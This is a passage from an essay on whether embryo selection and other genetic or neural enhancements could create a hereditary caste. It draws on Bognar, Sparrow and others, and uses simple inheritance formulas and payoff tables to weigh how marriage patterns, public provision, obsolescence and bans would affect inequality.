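Modafinil is a poor guide to embryo selection because it costs little more than coffee and any adult can start taking it. Loans are also less promising for parents than for students, who repay them from their own higher wages. Parents who borrowed to select an embryo would wait about twenty years for any return, and the extra wages would belong to the child.

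Fukuyama doubted that only the rich would have genetic enhancement. According to a review in The American Prospect, he expected that political pressure would eventually make democratic governments subsidise it for everyone.

Genetic enhancement might create a caste even if it were widely affordable. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal state in which nearly everyone can afford safe and effective enhancements. Many citizens distrust the government, scientists and large companies, and refuse the enhancements, as many people refused COVID-19 vaccines. Those who accept them tend to be better educated and richer already. Over generations, their descendants become healthier and more intelligent, while the refusers' descendants fall behind in the competition for good jobs.

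Bognar finds it surprisingly hard to say, on liberal principles, what the state would owe the unenhanced. Luck egalitarians, for example, hold that a disadvantage is unjust only if people did not bring it on themselves, and people who refuse enhancement choose theirs. But this reasoning fits those people better than their children, who would inherit the disadvantage without having refused anything.

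### How long would an inherited lead last?

Embryo selection could increase the transmission of wealth from parents to children (β in the formula from the first section), because rich parents could pay to have children with greater ability, and those children could use that ability to earn more. The children would still carry the favourable genes if they lost the money.

Genetic leads shrink quickly, however, unless people marry others like themselves. A child gets half of its genes from each parent. If a selected child grows up and has a family with someone of average genes, her children inherit on average only half her lead. Let r be the correlation between partners' genetic scores, from 0 if people pair at random to 1 if partners are always equally far from the average. The share of one parent's genetic lead that reaches a child is then

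β = (1 + r) / 2

Suppose that selection adds a gain, g, and that a family buys it again in every generation. If the family's lead is now L, the next generation's lead is βL + g. It stops growing when βL + g = L, that is, when

L = g / (1 − β)

The table uses a gain of 5 IQ points:

| Correlation between partners (r) | β | Lead of the selected child's great-grandchildren if nobody buys again | Limit if every generation buys |
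|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 points | 10 points |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 points | 17 points |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 points | 50 points |
| 1 | 1 | 5 points | No limit |

These figures assume that genetic gains add up, and they leave out money and schooling, which also pass between generations. Still, they suggest that marriage matters at least as much as price. If people paired at random, the advantage of a family that bought selection in every generation would level off at twice the gain from a single purchase. A caste would require a nearly closed marriage market, which may be why Silver's story includes anxious parents and infertile couples. Fortune (2017) raises a milder form of the same concern, that people already tend to marry others of similar background and that this concentrates advantages.

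Silver's prediction of separate species is the weakest part of his argument. He notes that breeders turned wolves into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations. But the two breeds can still interbreed, even though people have long kept them apart on purpose.

Public provision would change g. If every family got the same gain, new purchases would no longer separate rich from poor, and any lead from earlier years would fade at a rate set by marriage. Mehlman and Botkin concluded that a lottery was the only feasible way to share the technology fairly. Rich and poor families would be equally likely to win, so access would depend on luck rather than family advantage. In the formula, this raises the shocks rather than β. The winners' children would still inherit part of the benefit.

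### Height and disease resistance

Some enhancements benefit people only if others lack them. In *Enhancement and Equality*, Bognar (2012) uses height as an example of such a positional advantage. Taller people earn more on average, but if every child grew three centimetres taller, none would gain an advantage over the others and their parents would have paid for nothing.

Parents might still pay for enhancement. In Bognar's example, two couples each score 1 if neither enhances their child and 0 if both do. If only one couple does, it scores 2 and the other scores −1. Each couple is better off enhancing whatever the other does, so both enhance and score 0 instead of 1. The poorer couple also loses more, because it needed the money more. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses screening companies of pressuring parents to help their children compete from the start of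 life.

Disease resistance is mainly an absolute benefit. A child who cannot catch malaria is better off however many others are also protected. Longer life is similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight says most of its customers gain one to four years of healthy life. The blog's own test on a set of twenty embryos gave 1.66 years. But Bognar points out that healthy people also do better in the competition for jobs, so an absolute benefit that only some people have can still put the rest at a disadvantage. Intelligence is mixed, because it helps one applicant take a university place from another but also helps people find cures that everyone can use.

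Bognar's main model shows how enhancement could create inequality between people who start out equal. Two people each get ½ if neither enhances. If only one does, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets

½ × (1 − c)

where c is the cost to society of widespread enhancement, such as fiercer competition or less sympathy for the sick. The result depends on c:

| Social cost (c) | What the two people do | What they get |
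|---|---|---|
| −1 (a social benefit) | Both enhance | 1 and 1 |
| 0.5 | Both enhance | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 2 | One enhances and the other refrains | 1 and 0 |

When c is 2, each wants to enhance only if the other does not, because two enhanced people would get −½ each. Bognar expects existing wealth and power to settle which of them enhances, in which case enhancement would widen a gap that was already there.

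He extends the model to a whole population that meets in random pairs, and finds that a share 1/c will enhance. If c is 4, a quarter of the population enhances, a group he describes as a smaller enhanced elite. But in this version, enhanced people sometimes meet one another and bear the social cost, so they average 0.375, the same as unenhanced people and less than the 0.5 everyone would get if nobody enhanced. If the enhanced did better, more people would join them. Lasting inequality between the two groups therefore requires an accepted rule about who may enhance, or a barrier such as price.

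### Children who are soon out of date

Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, thinks the real division might be between people of different ages. People can replace a drug or an artificial limb, but an embryo gets only one set of genes. If enhancements improved as fast as phones and cameras do, a version would look clumsy after five years and be badly outdated after ten, and children would outdo everyone born a few years before them. The period when people are at their best relative to others, which Sparrow puts at 20 or 30 years today, might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

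Sparrow argues that people who want enhancements for absolute benefits, such as a better memory, would keep those benefits but still lose jobs and status to younger people with even better enhancements. Public provision would help only if governments kept everyone close to the latest version, which would be extremely expensive, and impossible for enhancements made to embryos. *Yesterday's child* (Sparrow, 2019) applies the argument to gene editing.

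If enhancements quickly became obsolete, a fixed caste of enhanced individuals would be unlikely, because today's enhanced children would rank below tomorrow's. A fixed caste of families could still form, since a rich family could buy the latest version for each new child, while a poorer one might manage it only once. If new enhancements replaced old ones, a family buying for the first time could catch up in one generation. If enhancements accumulated, as Silver assumes, early buyers would keep their lead.

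All this depends on fast progress. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* notes that critics dispute this assumption. Sparrow accepts that if improvements took decades, the gap between age groups might be no worse than today's gap between young and old. Embryo selection has so far shown little sign of making children obsolete. Researchers still doubt that it adds more than a few IQ points, and siblings often differ by more.

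### Brain implants

Brain implants are at an earlier stage as enhancements, and no implant on sale in 2025 made a healthy person cleverer. Cochlear implants have restored some hearing to deaf people for decades, and in 2025 companies such as Neuralink were testing implants that let small numbers of paralysed people control a computer by thought. Both kinds of device restore part of a lost ability.

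If such implants arrive, they could pass between generations only through money and parents' decisions. Early surgery might make those decisions matter more. Doctors advise fitting cochlear implants to children born deaf as soon as possible, because a young brain learns to use the signals more easily. Sparrow thinks other implants might also work best in small children. Those implants might later be hard to replace, since surgery can leave scars or damage the tissue that a newer model needs.

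An implant could also leave its owner worse off than people who never had one. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. The manufacturer then goes out of business, and the implant stops working. In the terms of the first section, that person had access to the technology but never controlled it.

### Would a ban help?

Veit thinks a ban would probably make inequality worse. Black markets would raise prices, and rich couples could travel to countries where the technology was legal. Police could not easily tell whether a child had been selected as an embryo, and no court could reasonably order the child's advantage undone. A law would also have to separate enhancement from medicine, although many treatments do some of both.

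Sparrow answers the claim that nobody can stop a useful technology by pointing out that governments decide which research to fund and license the surgeons and doctors who would have to provide enhancements. This is persuasive for technologies that still need years of public research, such as advanced gene editing, but less so for embryo screening, which companies already sell and which relies on ordinary IVF. In 2012, Bognar suggested letting the rich buy enhancements with real health benefits first, then providing them publicly once the price falls. He argued that public money would achieve the most among the least healthy, who have the most to gain.

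### What earlier gaps can tell us

Hereditary rank is very old and has never depended on genetic differences. Among the Tlingit and the Haida, people were born noble or slave, and law and custom were enough to keep the ranks apart. If an enhanced caste formed, law and custom could maintain it too, even if its biological advantage was small or imaginary.

Medicine offers a closer precedent. For most of history, according to Bognar's 2012 paper, rulers lived hardly longer than their subjects. From about 1700, European royal and ducal families began to benefit from new treatments, such as oranges for scurvy, cinchona bark for malaria and inoculation against smallpox. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family lived on average 12.5 years longer than the general population. These treatments took many decades to reach everyone else, and by then the rich had better ones. Bognar expects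 genetic medicine to follow the same course.

This history is a fairly good guide to who would get an enhancement first, how its price might fall and who might refuse it, but a poor guide to how others would catch up. In earlier cases, people caught up within their own lifetimes, as Thomas Platter did when he started school at 18, or by buying the same guns as their enemies. Nobody can directly seize or tax an inherited ability, although governments can tax the income from it.

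The value of an inherited ability can still change after birth. Children whose parents selected them for intelligence in 2026 will start work in the 2040s. In some of the experiments with AI tools, people's own skill already mattered much less once everyone had the same assistant.
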